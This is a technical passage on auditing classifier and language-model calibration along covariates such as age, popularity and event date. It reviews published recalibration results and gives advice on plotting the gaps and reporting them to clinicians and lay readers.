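A search can find errors that nobody thought to look for, such as those for the younger high-risk patients in San Francisco. A plot along a covariate averages away any interaction between the covariate and the model's confidence, which a search can also find. When a model takes text or images as input, few recorded variables describe that input, so a search may be the only way to find a pattern.

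Learned regions are harder to use than a single covariate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined one model's regions on a dataset with subject labels and found that each region contained a mix of subjects. They do not claim to explain why a region is miscalibrated. A doctor can act on "too confident for patients over 70", and another hospital can check it with two columns of data. To check a learned region, the hospital would need the trained network and the original model's activations, and a new random start would change the direction of the estimated error for 9% to 21% of cases.

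The plot along a named variable should therefore come first, followed by the same plot at a few levels of confidence. If Feng's test still rejects after that, the auditor can compare the cases with the largest predicted residuals to the rest on every recorded variable, looking for one that distinguishes the region the test found. Plotting calibration along that variable requires fresh cases, because the old ones were used to choose it. If no recorded variable separates the region from the rest, the auditor can still report its estimated size and show examples from it, but users won't be able to tell which of their own cases belong to it unless they run the same network.

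## What published audits found, and what recalibration changed

Besides the heart-disease network, Kelly and Smyth audited four classifiers, each along one variable. They measured the ECE and the VECE before recalibration, after recalibration based on the score alone, and after recalibration that also used the variable. The models are old, but the audits show which corrections work on which patterns of miscalibration.

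### Four audits along one variable each

Each cell below gives the ECE and then the VECE, in percent. The last column gives the estimated VECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get from noise alone, given the accuracy and the size of each test set.

| Prediction and covariate | Uncorrected | Score-based recalibration | Variable-based recalibration | Noise floor of the VECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
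| Income above $50,000, by age | 20.67 / 20.67 | 1.65 / 9.59 | 1.64 / 2.11 | 0.9 |
| Positive or negative Yelp review, by length | 1.93 / 1.93 | 1.73 / 0.37 | 1.70 / 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Bank customer opens a deposit, by age | 4.69 / 4.69 | 2.38 / 2.83 | 2.10 / 0.52 | 0.7 |
| Image category, by annotators' reaction time | 1.90 / 1.92 | 0.80 / 1.12 | 1.18 / 0.86 | 0.7 |

The income and bank models are small neural networks, the review model is a fine-tuned BERT language model, and the image model sorts pictures into ten categories. The score-based column shows beta calibration for income and reviews, Platt scaling for the bank, and, for the images, Dirichlet calibration, which extends beta calibration to many categories.

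Before correction, the ECE and the VECE were equal or nearly equal in every audit. The equality theorem explains this, since the models erred almost entirely in one direction. Score-based recalibration lowers confidence for all cases and removes the part of the gap they share. The remaining gap depends on how much the original gap varied with the covariate.

In the income audit, calibration varied a great deal with age. The network's error rate was highest around age 50 and much lower for younger and older people, while its average confidence was nearly the same at all ages. A correction that uses only confidence can raise or lower that average, but it can't make it follow the changes in error rate with age. The three score-based methods that Kelly and Smyth tried gave ECEs between 1.65% and 4.57%, yet the VECE stayed between 9.25% and 10.13%.

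The review model was right 98% of the time, which left little room for its gap to vary with length. Beta calibration brought the VECE close to the noise floor, and the further drop to 0.23% is too small to distinguish from chance. But scaling-binning, which fits a curve and then replaces its outputs with averages within bins, raised both errors to 4.23%. With 98% accuracy, the model can't be overconfident by more than two points on average, so scaling-binning must have made it underconfident on many reviews.

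Platt scaling lowered the bank model's confidence by about the same amount at every age, which left the model underconfident for most customers and overconfident for the youngest and oldest. The VECE was higher for account balance than for age, at 5.35% before correction and 4.17% after Platt scaling. Since 5.35% exceeds the original ECE of 4.69%, the model was probably underconfident at some balances even before correction, when it was strongly overconfident overall.

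### Correcting along the covariate

Kelly and Smyth's variable-based recalibration adapts an earlier method called probability calibration trees. It has four steps:

1. Set aside calibration cases that played no part in training and will play none in testing.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the outcome from the covariate alone. The tree divides the covariate into ranges by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is under 35. Two rounds of questions give at most four ranges, and each range must hold at least a tenth of the calibration cases.
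3. Fit a separate beta calibration curve to the cases in each range.
4. For a new case, find its range and apply that range's curve to the model's output.

This worked well for income, where the VECE fell from 9.59% to 2.11% and the ECE stayed the same. The VECE is still well above the noise floor, probably because four ranges can only roughly follow a gap that changes with every year of age. For the bank, the corrected VECE of 0.52% is no higher than a calibrated model would score.

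Recalibration worked less well in the image audit. The VECE fell by 0.26 points, but the ECE rose from 0.80% to 1.18%, and accuracy dropped to 96.0%, from 97.2% before any correction. On 3,943 test images, that is about 158 errors instead of 110. Kelly and Smyth say that their method does not tend to degrade accuracy significantly. That is true of their other three models, but 48 extra errors is a lot to accept for a change in VECE that may be noise.

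Scarce data probably caused the loss. With ten categories, Dirichlet calibration has 110 parameters to fit, and a range could hold as few as 200 calibration images, about six of which the classifier would get wrong. The tree may also have split in the wrong places, because it splits at reaction times where the mix of categories changes, and the classifier's calibration need not change at those times. An analyst can avoid this by training the tree to predict the residual.

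Splitting also creates jumps. If the tree divides people at 35, a 34-year-old and a 35-year-old with the same network output can get quite different corrected probabilities. Kelly and Smyth tried a smooth alternative that adds the covariate to the beta calibration formula:

$$\sigma\big(a \ln p - b \ln(1-p) + c + d\,v + e\,v^2\big)$$

It did slightly better than the tree for income (VECE 1.87%) and worse for the bank (1.13%). For the reviews, it left beta calibration's errors unchanged. They used the squared term only for income and the bank, so the reviews got a straight line, which can't follow an error rate that is lowest at medium lengths. They judged the tree more reliable overall.

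The formula also has a weakness that the VECE would not reveal. The covariate shifts the whole curve up or down, but *a* and *b* stay the same at every age. If a model's confidences are too far apart for the young and too close together for the old, as in the four-cell example, the formula can't fix both problems. Separate curves can fix both if the tree splits in the right place.

### Effects on other variables and on the ranking of cases

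Correcting by one variable can improve or worsen calibration along another. In the income audit, correcting by age lowered the VECE for all five other numeric variables, including weekly working hours (from 7.94% to 6.02%). In the bank audit, correcting by age lowered the VECE for account balance from 4.17% to 3.22%. Kelly and Smyth found no case of real harm, but they say they have no theory to rule it out, and an invented example shows that it can happen.

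| Patients | Share | Gap before | Gap after correcting by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low blood pressure | 40% | +2 | −1.2 |
| Young, high blood pressure | 10% | +8 | +4.8 |
| Old, low blood pressure | 10% | −8 | −4.8 |
| Old, high blood pressure | 40% | −2 | +1.2 |

Before the correction, the average gap is zero both for patients with low blood pressure and for those with high blood pressure. It is +3.2 points for young patients and −3.2 for old ones, so the analyst raises confidence by 3.2 points for the young and lowers it by 3.2 for the old. The model is then overconfident by 1.9 points for patients with low blood pressure and underconfident by 1.9 for those with high blood pressure. The correction is still worthwhile because the joint error across the four groups falls from 3.2 to 1.9 points, but someone who checked only blood pressure would think it had made a well-calibrated model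 worse.

A network can need a correction for age even when age is one of its inputs, and *Heterogeneous Calibration* (Durfee, Gupta and Basu, 2022) offers an explanation. A large network partly memorizes its training data, so the intricate patterns it learns look more accurate during training than they are, and it gives too little weight to simple, moderately useful ones. In the paper's constructed example, a yes-or-no feature should have a weight of about 3.6, but training on the memorized data gives it about 1.8.

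Doubling that weight raises the AUC from about 0.83 to 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A single increasing recalibration curve can't change the AUC, because it leaves all cases in the same order. Fitting separate curves to different parts of the data can reorder cases across those parts, so variable-based recalibration may improve a model's ranking as well as its probabilities.

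### Closeness to other data in 504 image classifiers

Xiong and colleagues found that most of 504 image classifiers were less accurate on isolated images than on crowded ones at similar confidence. They sorted the images into five equal groups by closeness to other data and drew 10,000 from the most isolated fifth. They matched each to an image from the most crowded fifth, repeated the matching in the other direction, and discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. Their "bias index" is the accuracy on the crowded images minus the accuracy on the isolated ones.

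The index tended to be larger in more accurate classifiers. Among accurate classifiers, it was larger in transformers than in convolutional networks.

Temperature scaling barely changed the index. That is what one should expect, because the matched pairs still have similar confidence after scaling, and scaling does not change which answers are right. A user who checked only the ECE would see a large improvement. Xiong and colleagues also computed the joint calibration error for confidence and closeness, which they call PIECE:

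| Model and correction | ECE | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| Species in photographs, uncorrected | 4.85% | 4.91% |
| … with temperature scaling | 2.03% | 2.34% |
| … with temperature scaling and closeness | 0.70% | 1.43% |
| Topics of Yahoo questions, uncorrected | 4.56% | 4.73% |
| … with temperature scaling | 0.50% | 2.22% |
| … with temperature scaling and closeness | 0.42% | 1.34% |

For the Yahoo questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE to about a ninth of its original value but only halved the joint error. Some of the joint error is noise, because it is calculated over 150 cells and the photographs provide about 333 test cases per cell. If the confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model would still have a joint error of about 1.7%. The final 1.43% for the photographs may therefore contain no real error, and part of the earlier 2.34% is also noise.

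Their correction, ProCal, comes in two versions. One estimates how common each combination of confidence *s* and closeness *d* is among right answers, *f*₁(*s*, *d*), and among wrong answers, *f*₀(*s*, *d*). With overall accuracy *a*, Bayes' rule gives the corrected confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s, d) = \frac{a\, f_1(s,d)}{a\, f_1(s,d) + (1-a)\, f_0(s,d)}$$

For example, if the model is right 80% of the time overall and a combination is half as common among right answers as among wrong ones, the corrected confidence is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%.

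The other version divides the calibration cases into a grid by confidence and closeness, then shifts each confidence by half the gap in its cell. Halving the shift limits the damage from noisy cells but leaves half of every real gap in place. Xiong and colleagues prove for two classes that, with plenty of data, a full shift would lower the Brier score by the average squared gap. A half shift would lower it by three quarters of that amount.

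The closeness correction did not always reduce the joint error, although Xiong and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They fitted corrections on sentence pairs from some genres of text and tested them on other genres. In that test, adding the closeness correction after isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve, raised the ECE from 0.88% to 1.43% and the joint error from 2.46% to 2.61%. The method also needs a stored reference set at prediction time so that it can measure closeness.

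### Language models and difficulty

Recent studies have examined language models along difficulty, popularity and date, but few of them compare a probability with accuracy at each value.

| Study | Covariate | Source of confidence | Result along the covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Width of the allowed error | Stated probability | Confidence and true probability |
| Abdallah, Ali and colleagues | Popularity of the chosen option | Probability of the option's letter | Confidence and accuracy in three groups |
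| Ni, Bi and colleagues | Popularity of the generated answer | Average probability of the answer's tokens | Correlations with confidence |
| Qian, Wang and colleagues | Date of the fact | Claim to know or to be guessing | Rate of claims and accuracy |

The life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues is the cleanest of these because life tables give the true probability. Their results for individual models show that rankings by ECE and by how calibration changes with difficulty can differ. In the next table, the slope is how many points a model's overconfidence rises when a question becomes one point harder.

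| Model | Average true probability | Average stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5% | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 9.8% | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 0.053 |

All four models guessed about equally well, and the best possible average was 56.8%, so they differed mainly in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3's slope of nearly 1 means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash was overconfident by 9.8 points on average, which equals its ECE, so it was overconfident at practically every confidence level. Lowering all its confidences would remove most of the error. GPT-4o had a slightly lower ECE, but its average overconfidence was only 5.3 points, so it was underconfident at some confidence levels. Its overconfidence also grew three times as fast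 with difficulty as Gemini's.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The test also covers only one kind of question.

### Popularity of the answer

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six language models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by its links from Wikipedia pages in different languages, and its association with the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They took confidence to be the average probability of the answer's tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates one at a time.

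Even among wrong answers, confidence was usually higher when the association was stronger. After controlling for popularity, the rank correlation was 0.66 for ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs but only 0.04 for those about basketball. Ni and colleagues do not plot accuracy minus confidence against either variable, so their results do not show how large the gap is for obscure or famous answers.

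Their recalibration experiment is more informative for an auditor. They trained one small network to correct the confidence from the confidence alone, and an identical network that also received the association count. On the natural mix of right and wrong answers, the results were:

| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.513 | 0.421 |
| Corrected from confidence alone | 0.031 | 0.103 |
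| Corrected from confidence and association | 0.041 | 0.081 |

Adding the covariate lowered the Brier score by 0.022, even though the covariate looked useless or slightly harmful when judged by the ECE. If the corrected versions with and without the covariate are both close to calibrated, that drop is roughly the average squared difference between their probabilities, so the covariate typically moved a probability by about 15 points (the square root of 0.022). Correcting on confidence alone had given the same probability to answers with very different chances of being right.

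Most of the headline fall in ECE attributed to popularity, from 0.356 to 0.050, comes from ordinary recalibration, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. When a model's accuracy was very high or very low, they also discarded cases to balance right and wrong answers, which changes the gap between confidence and accuracy that ECE measures.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and scored each option's popularity from 0 to 1 by Wikipedia page views. When models chose options scoring above 0.7, their confidence averaged about 52% and their accuracy about 3%. For less popular choices, confidence and accuracy differed by about six percentage points at most.

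Much of this gap comes from how the questions were built. In the version that Abdallah and colleagues call the popular trap, every wrong option is more popular than the right one. Only about 4% of the right answers in this dataset have a popularity above 0.7, so a model that picks a very popular option is almost certain to be wrong, and it has no information about how the questions were built. The trap did not make the questions harder. Across all models and four datasets, average accuracy was 43.8% with the trap, 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, and 43.3% when all the wrong options were less popular than the right one.

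Abdallah and colleagues point out that 29% of the errors in the trap version became right answers when the wrong options were less popular. The figure was 27% when the wrong options were chosen at random, so most of that effect comes simply from changing the options. An audit of how calibration varies with popularity needs questions whose wrong options resemble those that users will encounter.

### Event dates and forecast horizons

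A language model's confidence should fall for facts after the date its knowledge ends. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this on 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation and share prices. One question asked the model for the value, and another asked it to choose a value and, in the same answer, say whether it knew the value or was guessing.

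On facts where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer, GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. It claimed to know only 38% of the full set, yet it was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. Llama-3.3-70B was instead overconfident on recent facts. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts dated up to early 2023.

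Qian and colleagues use different thresholds to date the end of a model's knowledge and the end of its claims to know, so a lag of one or two quarters would mean little, but the lag they found was seven quarters. These results do not give a calibration gap in percentage points, because a claim to know is not a probability. The claims also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

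Other studies that measure changes over time leave out confidence or merge it with accuracy. *TiEBe* (2025) plots only accuracy and refusals. Across several models, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more often on the later events.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that the Brier score of forecasts jumped by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at its knowledge cutoff in September 2024, and by about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at its cutoff in January 2025. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on questions from before the cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, so the later questions were not much harder. The models averaged 0.24 after their cutoffs, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. That score could come from cautious forecasts with little information or from better-informed forecasts with too much confidence,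 and the two call for different corrections.

The same ambiguity affects *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which plots the Brier score against the time left until an event is decided. Forecasts generally improved as the event approached, and prediction markets overtook the language models in the final hours. To turn either study into a calibration audit, the researchers would only need to plot the average forecast and the event frequency along the same axis.

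### Choosing a remedy

If the gap is about the same along the covariate, as it was for the Yelp reviews, score-based recalibration is enough. It needs few calibration cases because it estimates only a handful of parameters, shared across all cases. If the gap changes along the covariate, the correction should use the covariate, provided its value is available whenever the model makes a prediction. Annotators' reaction time isn't available for a new image until people have classified it.

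The correction is itself an estimate and can do harm where the data are thin. Suppose a range of the covariate has a true gap *g* and *n* calibration cases with confidence near *s*. Leaving the gap alone gives a squared error of *g*². Shifting the confidences by the estimated gap replaces this with *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* on average. The shift therefore helps only if

$$\lvert g \rvert > \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

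The bank audit had 1,000 calibration cases, and its smallest permitted range held 100 of them. At a model confidence of 89%, correcting a range that small helps only if the gap between confidence and accuracy exceeds about three points. With less data, the analyst can use fewer ranges or apply only part of the correction, as Xiong and colleagues do.

Adding the covariate to the model and retraining is the better choice when the model lacks information that could change its answers, because recalibration mostly leaves those answers unchanged. In the earlier example of blood samples, a doctor could learn from recalibration that results from delayed samples are right only half the time, while a model trained with the delay as an input might learn to read those samples better. If the covariate is already an input, as age was in the income network, the analyst can retrain with stronger protection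 against overfitting or try a simpler model. Recalibration is the practical option for anyone who cannot retrain the model.

More data are needed when there are too few cases at some values to estimate the calibration gap, or when accuracy at those values is too low to be useful. Correcting an overstated confidence from 80% to 55% helps, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate. The classifiers that Xiong and colleagues studied overfitted most on isolated images, which suggests that they needed more such images. A language model needs newer training data or access to current sources to handle events after its cutoff.

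After any of these changes, the analyst needs a fresh test set. Beta calibration is a form of logistic regression, so the average class-probability gap in each range is zero in its own calibration data, even if the correction has fitted only noise. The data used to find the gap are no better for this test if they were also used to choose the covariate or the ranges.

The new cases should come from the population that will use the model, because corrections do not always transfer. When Ni and colleagues applied corrections to a different kind of question from the one used for fitting, the version with the association count had an ECE of 0.147, compared with 0.137 for confidence alone. The analyst should measure accuracy and the Brier score on the new cases, as well as the ECE and the VECE, and repeat the plots for other important covariates. Accuracy is needed because the correction in the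 image audit would have looked like an improvement if judged by the VECE alone.

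## Presenting the result to people who will use it

Most people who act on a calibration audit did not carry it out. A developer may retrain the model, a doctor may trust it less for some patients, and a hospital may change the confidence below which it asks for a second opinion. They need to see whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, by how much, at which values of the variable, and how many cases the estimate is based on.

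### A figure with three panels

The top panel plots the observed error rate and the predicted error rate, which is one minus the model's average confidence, against the covariate. In the running example, the predicted error rate is flat at 20%, while the observed error rate rises from 14% for people in their thirties to 26% for people in their seventies. The horizontal axis should use the covariate's own units, such as years or characters. If a few very long texts require a logarithmic axis, its labels should still give lengths in characters.

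Error rates are easier to read than accuracies when a model is usually right. Before correction, the Yelp review model was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of about 99.9%, so the two curves would nearly touch on an accuracy axis from 0 to 100%. The corresponding error rates, 2% and about 0.1%, make it easy to see that the model made more than fifteen times as many mistakes as its confidence implied. Kelly and Smyth also find error rates more intuitive for accurate models, though they do not report testing this on readers. For a model that is right 60% of the time, error rates and accuracies are about equally easy to read.

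The middle panel plots the signed gap, which is the predicted error minus the observed error. The top panel also shows this gap, as the distance between the curves, but people judge that distance badly. IMI PROTECT's *Examples of line graphs used in a visual perception experiment*, a page from a European drug-safety project, reproduces a 1984 test by Cleveland and McGill in which volunteers had trouble estimating the vertical distance between two curves.

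In *Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts*, Knittel, Awuah and colleagues (2024) showed 31 people charts of two companies' revenues and asked at which of two times the difference was larger. Both lines sloped the same way and were steeper at one of the two times. With plain lines, people were right in 66.5% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Across all chart designs, they were right 89% of the time when the larger difference was at the flatter point, but only 61% of the time when it was at the steeper one. Where the lines are steep, people seem to judge something close to the shortest distance between them, which is smaller than the vertical distance.

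Vertical gridlines raised the success rate to 72.1% and helped slightly more when they ran through the points people had to compare. But they made people less accurate when the larger difference was at the flatter point. A separate panel showing the gap avoids the comparison altogether, although Knittel and colleagues did not test one.

The gap panel needs a zero line with a label on each side, such as "right more often than stated" above and "right less often than stated" below. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) cites research that found the scale of an axis affects how important an effect looks, whatever the type of chart. An axis from −1 to +1 points would make a trivial gap look alarming. The auditor can shade the range of gaps too small to matter, such as ±2 points, and use the same scale for every model in the report.

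The bottom panel is a histogram of the covariate. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* warns that reliability diagrams can mislead when some bins hold few cases. A plot against age can mislead for the same reason. Van Calster and colleagues draw separate histograms for patients with and without the disease. An auditor can do the same for right and wrong answers, because even a large bin may contain very few errors. At 98% accuracy, a bin of 250 cases would contain only about five errors. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If the same minimum applied to right and wrong answers, an audit of a model with 98% accuracy would need about 10,000 cases.

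A reliability diagram should appear beside the figure, as it does in Kelly and Smyth's plot of the heart-disease network, because either plot can look perfect while the other shows a serious error.

### How people read calibration plots and uncertainty bands

There is little direct evidence about how well people read calibration plots. For *Calibrate* (2022), Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues interviewed four machine-learning practitioners who already used reliability diagrams. Most also plotted the distribution of the predictions to see where the calibration estimate was less reliable. One sometimes drew error bars but often showed only the distribution, because most colleagues could tell from it where the estimates varied most.

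The same four practitioners then tried a new interactive tool on a model that predicts income, thinking aloud as they worked. One of them mistook the steps in a calibration curve for sharp changes in calibration, when they came from the method used to draw the curve. This practitioner found a smooth version much more intuitive. An auditor should therefore plot bins as separate points, perhaps with a smooth curve through them, rather than join them into a staircase.

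Feedback on the tool was very positive, but it came from four people who were not asked any questions with right or wrong answers. A study like this can reveal a misreading but can't show how common it is, and Xenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a quantitative user study would be helpful. Liking a display is also a poor sign of understanding it. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) gave 160 people information about the benefits and side effects of painkillers and found that they chose between displays largely by attractiveness, not by how well they understood them. An auditor testing a figure should ask a few intended readers at which ages the model is too confident, not which version they prefer.

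Researchers have tested uncertainty intervals more thoroughly, though not in calibration plots. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) showed 113 researchers results from an invented drug trial, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.8, and asked how confident they were, from 0 to 1, that the drug had an effect. Between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06, where the evidence barely changes, an average participant's confidence fell by an estimated 0.29 with a plain 95% interval, but by only 0.15 with an interval that faded out gradually beyond its 95% limits, whether or not its width also tapered. Participants who worked in statistics and machine learning had the largest drops.

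This matters for age bands whose interval ends close to zero. With plain bars, many readers would call the gap real if the interval just excludes zero and dismiss it if the interval just includes zero. Drawing the interval with faded edges should reduce this tendency, though it did not remove it in the experiment.

Some readers also misread intervals. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) lists several known errors: treating all values inside an error bar as equally likely, ignoring the uncertainty, and confusing confidence intervals with standard-error bars, which even experts do. The caption should therefore say that the band is a 95% confidence interval for the average gap at each age.

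A narrow interval around an average can also make individual outcomes seem more predictable than they are. In an experiment reported in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), people overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for it, when they saw confidence intervals for the average instead of prediction intervals, which show how much individual outcomes vary. Prediction intervals don't help in a calibration audit, because each answer is either right or wrong, but counts can serve the same purpose. From "right for 74 of every 100 people in their seventies, where its confidence implied 80", readers can see that the model is still right for most people in that group.

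When the covariate is a personal trait such as age, there is another reason to show counts. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) reports that charts of social outcomes can encourage stereotyping if they hide the variation within groups. A reader who sees only a curve that falls with age may conclude that the model's answers about old people are worthless.

Emphasizing the central line seems to be a smaller problem. Kale and colleagues compared eight designs in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* and found that marking the average biased people's estimates and decisions only slightly.

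### Four displays for a lay reader

A patient representative or a hospital manager may have time to look at only one display. The first misreading below comes from experiments, and the others are inferences from how each display works.

| Display | What it shows at a glance | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Observed and predicted error | How often the model is wrong, and where the curves cross | The gap looks too small where both curves are steep |
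| Signed gap | Where the model is over- or underconfident, and by how much | A positive gap means the model is good at those ages |
| Cumulative plot | Long stretches with a steady gap | The highest point marks the worst age |
| Table of age bands | The figures for the reader's own age group | Calibration changes suddenly at the edge of a band |

The gap curve also doesn't show how often the model is wrong. A three-point gap looks the same whether the error rate is 4% or 40%, but at 4% the model may be making four times as many mistakes as it predicts.

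The cumulative plot belongs in a technical appendix because readers who don't know to look at its slope can misread it. In the running example, the curve peaks in the fifties, where the model is perfectly calibrated, so a reader who looks for the peak will conclude that calibration is worst there. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues favour the plot on the grounds that slopes are easy to perceive precisely, which may be true for readers who know to look at them.

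For lay readers, the safest single display is probably a table of three to five bands, with accuracy and average confidence as counts out of 100. The gap curve is the best addition to it. There is some evidence that lay readers lose little without a graph. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* describes an experiment in which 219 women read about survival after breast cancer treatment in a block of text, a bar graph or an array of icons. Between 82% and 84% of each group answered all three questions about the general message correctly. Survival rates are simpler than calibration gaps, so the result may not carry over fully.

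### Counting the decisions that would change

A six-point gap between confidence and accuracy means little to someone deciding whether to keep using a model. When users act on a confidence threshold, the auditor can report how many cases would cross the threshold if confidence matched accuracy.

Suppose the model in the running example now varies its confidence. In every age band, it gives a confidence of 70% to 500 people, 80% to 1,000 people, and 90% to 500 people, so the average is still 80%. The gaps at each age are the same as before and apply equally at all three confidence levels. The hospital has a doctor review every case with a confidence below 75%.

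| Age | Gap | True accuracy at stated confidences of 70%, 80% and 90% | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | +6 | 76%, 86%, 96% | 500 cases no longer need review |
| 40–49 | +3 | 73%, 83%, 93% | None |
| 50–59 | 0 | 70%, 80%, 90% | None |
| 60–69 | −3 | 67%, 77%, 87% | None |
| 70–79 | −6 | 64%, 74%, 84% | 1,000 more cases need review |

In total, 1,500 of the 10,000 decisions change, but the number of reviews rises by only 500, from 2,500 to 3,000. A hospital that looked only at its workload would see a third of the changes. The auditor should report added and dropped reviews separately, because the added ones protect older patients and the dropped ones save doctors' time.

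The number of changed decisions does not show how much the changes are worth. A threshold of 75% makes sense if avoiding one uncorrected mistake is worth four reviews. Reviewing the 1,000 older people is then worthwhile if it catches more than 250 mistakes, and it catches 260 if the doctor spots them all. No longer reviewing the 500 younger people saves 500 reviews, which are worth 125 mistakes, and lets 120 mistakes through. The total benefit of changing 1,500 decisions is therefore equivalent to avoiding only 15 mistakes. It is this small because the true accuracy of every case that moves is within one percentage point of the threshold, where reviewing a case is about as good as not reviewing it.

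With a threshold of 79%, the 1,000 people in their sixties and the 1,000 in their seventies with a stated confidence of 80% should all have a review, since the model is right for only 77% and 74% of them, respectively. This changes 2,000 decisions, and the benefit is 1,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.05, or the equivalent of 70 mistakes. The number of changed decisions is a third higher than before, but the benefit is almost five times as large.

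The uncertainty in the gap also makes the count uncertain. For people in their seventies, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −7.9 to −4.1 points. At −4.1, a stated 80% would mean 75.9%, and none of these people would need a review under the 75% threshold. The younger group's 500 changes also fall to zero at the lower end of its interval. An honest report for that threshold would therefore give a range from none to 1,500. For the 79% threshold, the same calculation gives 2,000 to 3,000, so that finding is much more certain.

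An auditor with real data can add the estimated gap to each case's confidence and compare the result with the threshold. If the gap varies with confidence as well as age, the auditor needs to use the gap estimated as a function of both, at confidences near the threshold.

### A summary in five sentences

A written summary of the original running example, in which every confidence is 80%, could read as follows:

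> The audit covered 10,000 people aged 30 to 79, with 2,000 in each ten-year age band, and none of their records were used to build the model. The model gave every answer a confidence of 80%, which was too low for younger people and too high for older people. It was right for 86 of every 100 people in their thirties, falling steadily to 74 of every 100 in their seventies. These figures have a margin of error of about two points, so the gaps from 80% in the youngest and oldest bands are far too large to be chance, while any gap for people in their fifties is probably smaller than two points. The audit did not cover other hospitals or anyone under 30 or over 79, and it did not check whether the pattern differs between men and women.

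The statement "The model has a VECE of 3.6% for age" is correct, but a doctor can't use it because it gives neither the direction of the error nor the ages at which it occurs. A model that is overconfident by 3.6 points for everyone has the same VECE, and so does one that is perfectly calibrated for 90% of patients and off by 36 points for the rest.

Without the number of cases and bins, even a statistician cannot tell how far the figure is above the noise floor. A lay reader will not know the abbreviation and may well mistake the figure for an error rate, which would make the model seem excellent.

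### What a report must state so that others can check it

In one of Xenopoulos and colleagues' examples, a breast-cancer classifier, changing from eight bins to ten was enough to alter the conclusion that a reader might draw from the reliability diagram. Similar choices arise at every step of an audit, so the report should state:

- **The covariate.** Its definition and units, when someone recorded it, how many cases lack it, and whether the model receives it. Developers will want the last point in particular, since many of the practitioners in the *Calibrate* interviews responded to a badly calibrated subgroup by designing new inputs instead of recalibrating.
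- **The cases.** Where and when they came from, which ones the auditor left out, whether any played a part in training or recalibration, and whether some people appear more than once.
- **The gap.** Whether it concerns the predicted answer or the probability of one class, and what a positive value means.
- **The estimate.** The edges of the bins, or the type of smoother and its span, and what happened with a different setting.
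- **The interval.** Its level, whether it holds at one age or along the whole curve, and how it allows for repeated cases from one person.
- **The test.** The null hypothesis, the p-value, and the VECE that a calibrated model would get from noise.
- **The search.** How many covariates, age ranges and models the auditor looked at, and whether fresh cases confirmed the finding.

The list should come with a table showing the number of cases, the number of right answers and the average confidence in each bin. Anyone can use those three columns to recompute the gaps and the VECE, or reweight the bins for another population. Computing the ECE requires a second table, with the cases grouped by confidence.

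### Clinical guidance, model cards and interactive tools

Clinical guidelines already recommend part of this. Van Calster and colleagues note that TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, recommends reporting calibration. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, recommends that researchers state every performance measure and plot they used and why they chose it. *Beyond AUC*, a review for cancer doctors, states that a model with poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for clinical use, however well it separates patients. Net benefit weighs correct decisions against the harm of unnecessary ones at a given threshold, much as the review example does.

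Many medical papers do not report even a model's overall calibration, let alone how it varies with age. *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases* found that 70 of 71 studies reported the AUC, but 30 reported no calibration at all.

Outside medicine, the natural place for the result is a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended use and its performance in different groups. Kelly and Smyth cite model cards as part of a broad call to measure performance separately for sensitive groups. The five-sentence summary and the three-panel figure would fit on the card, next to the usual table of results by group.

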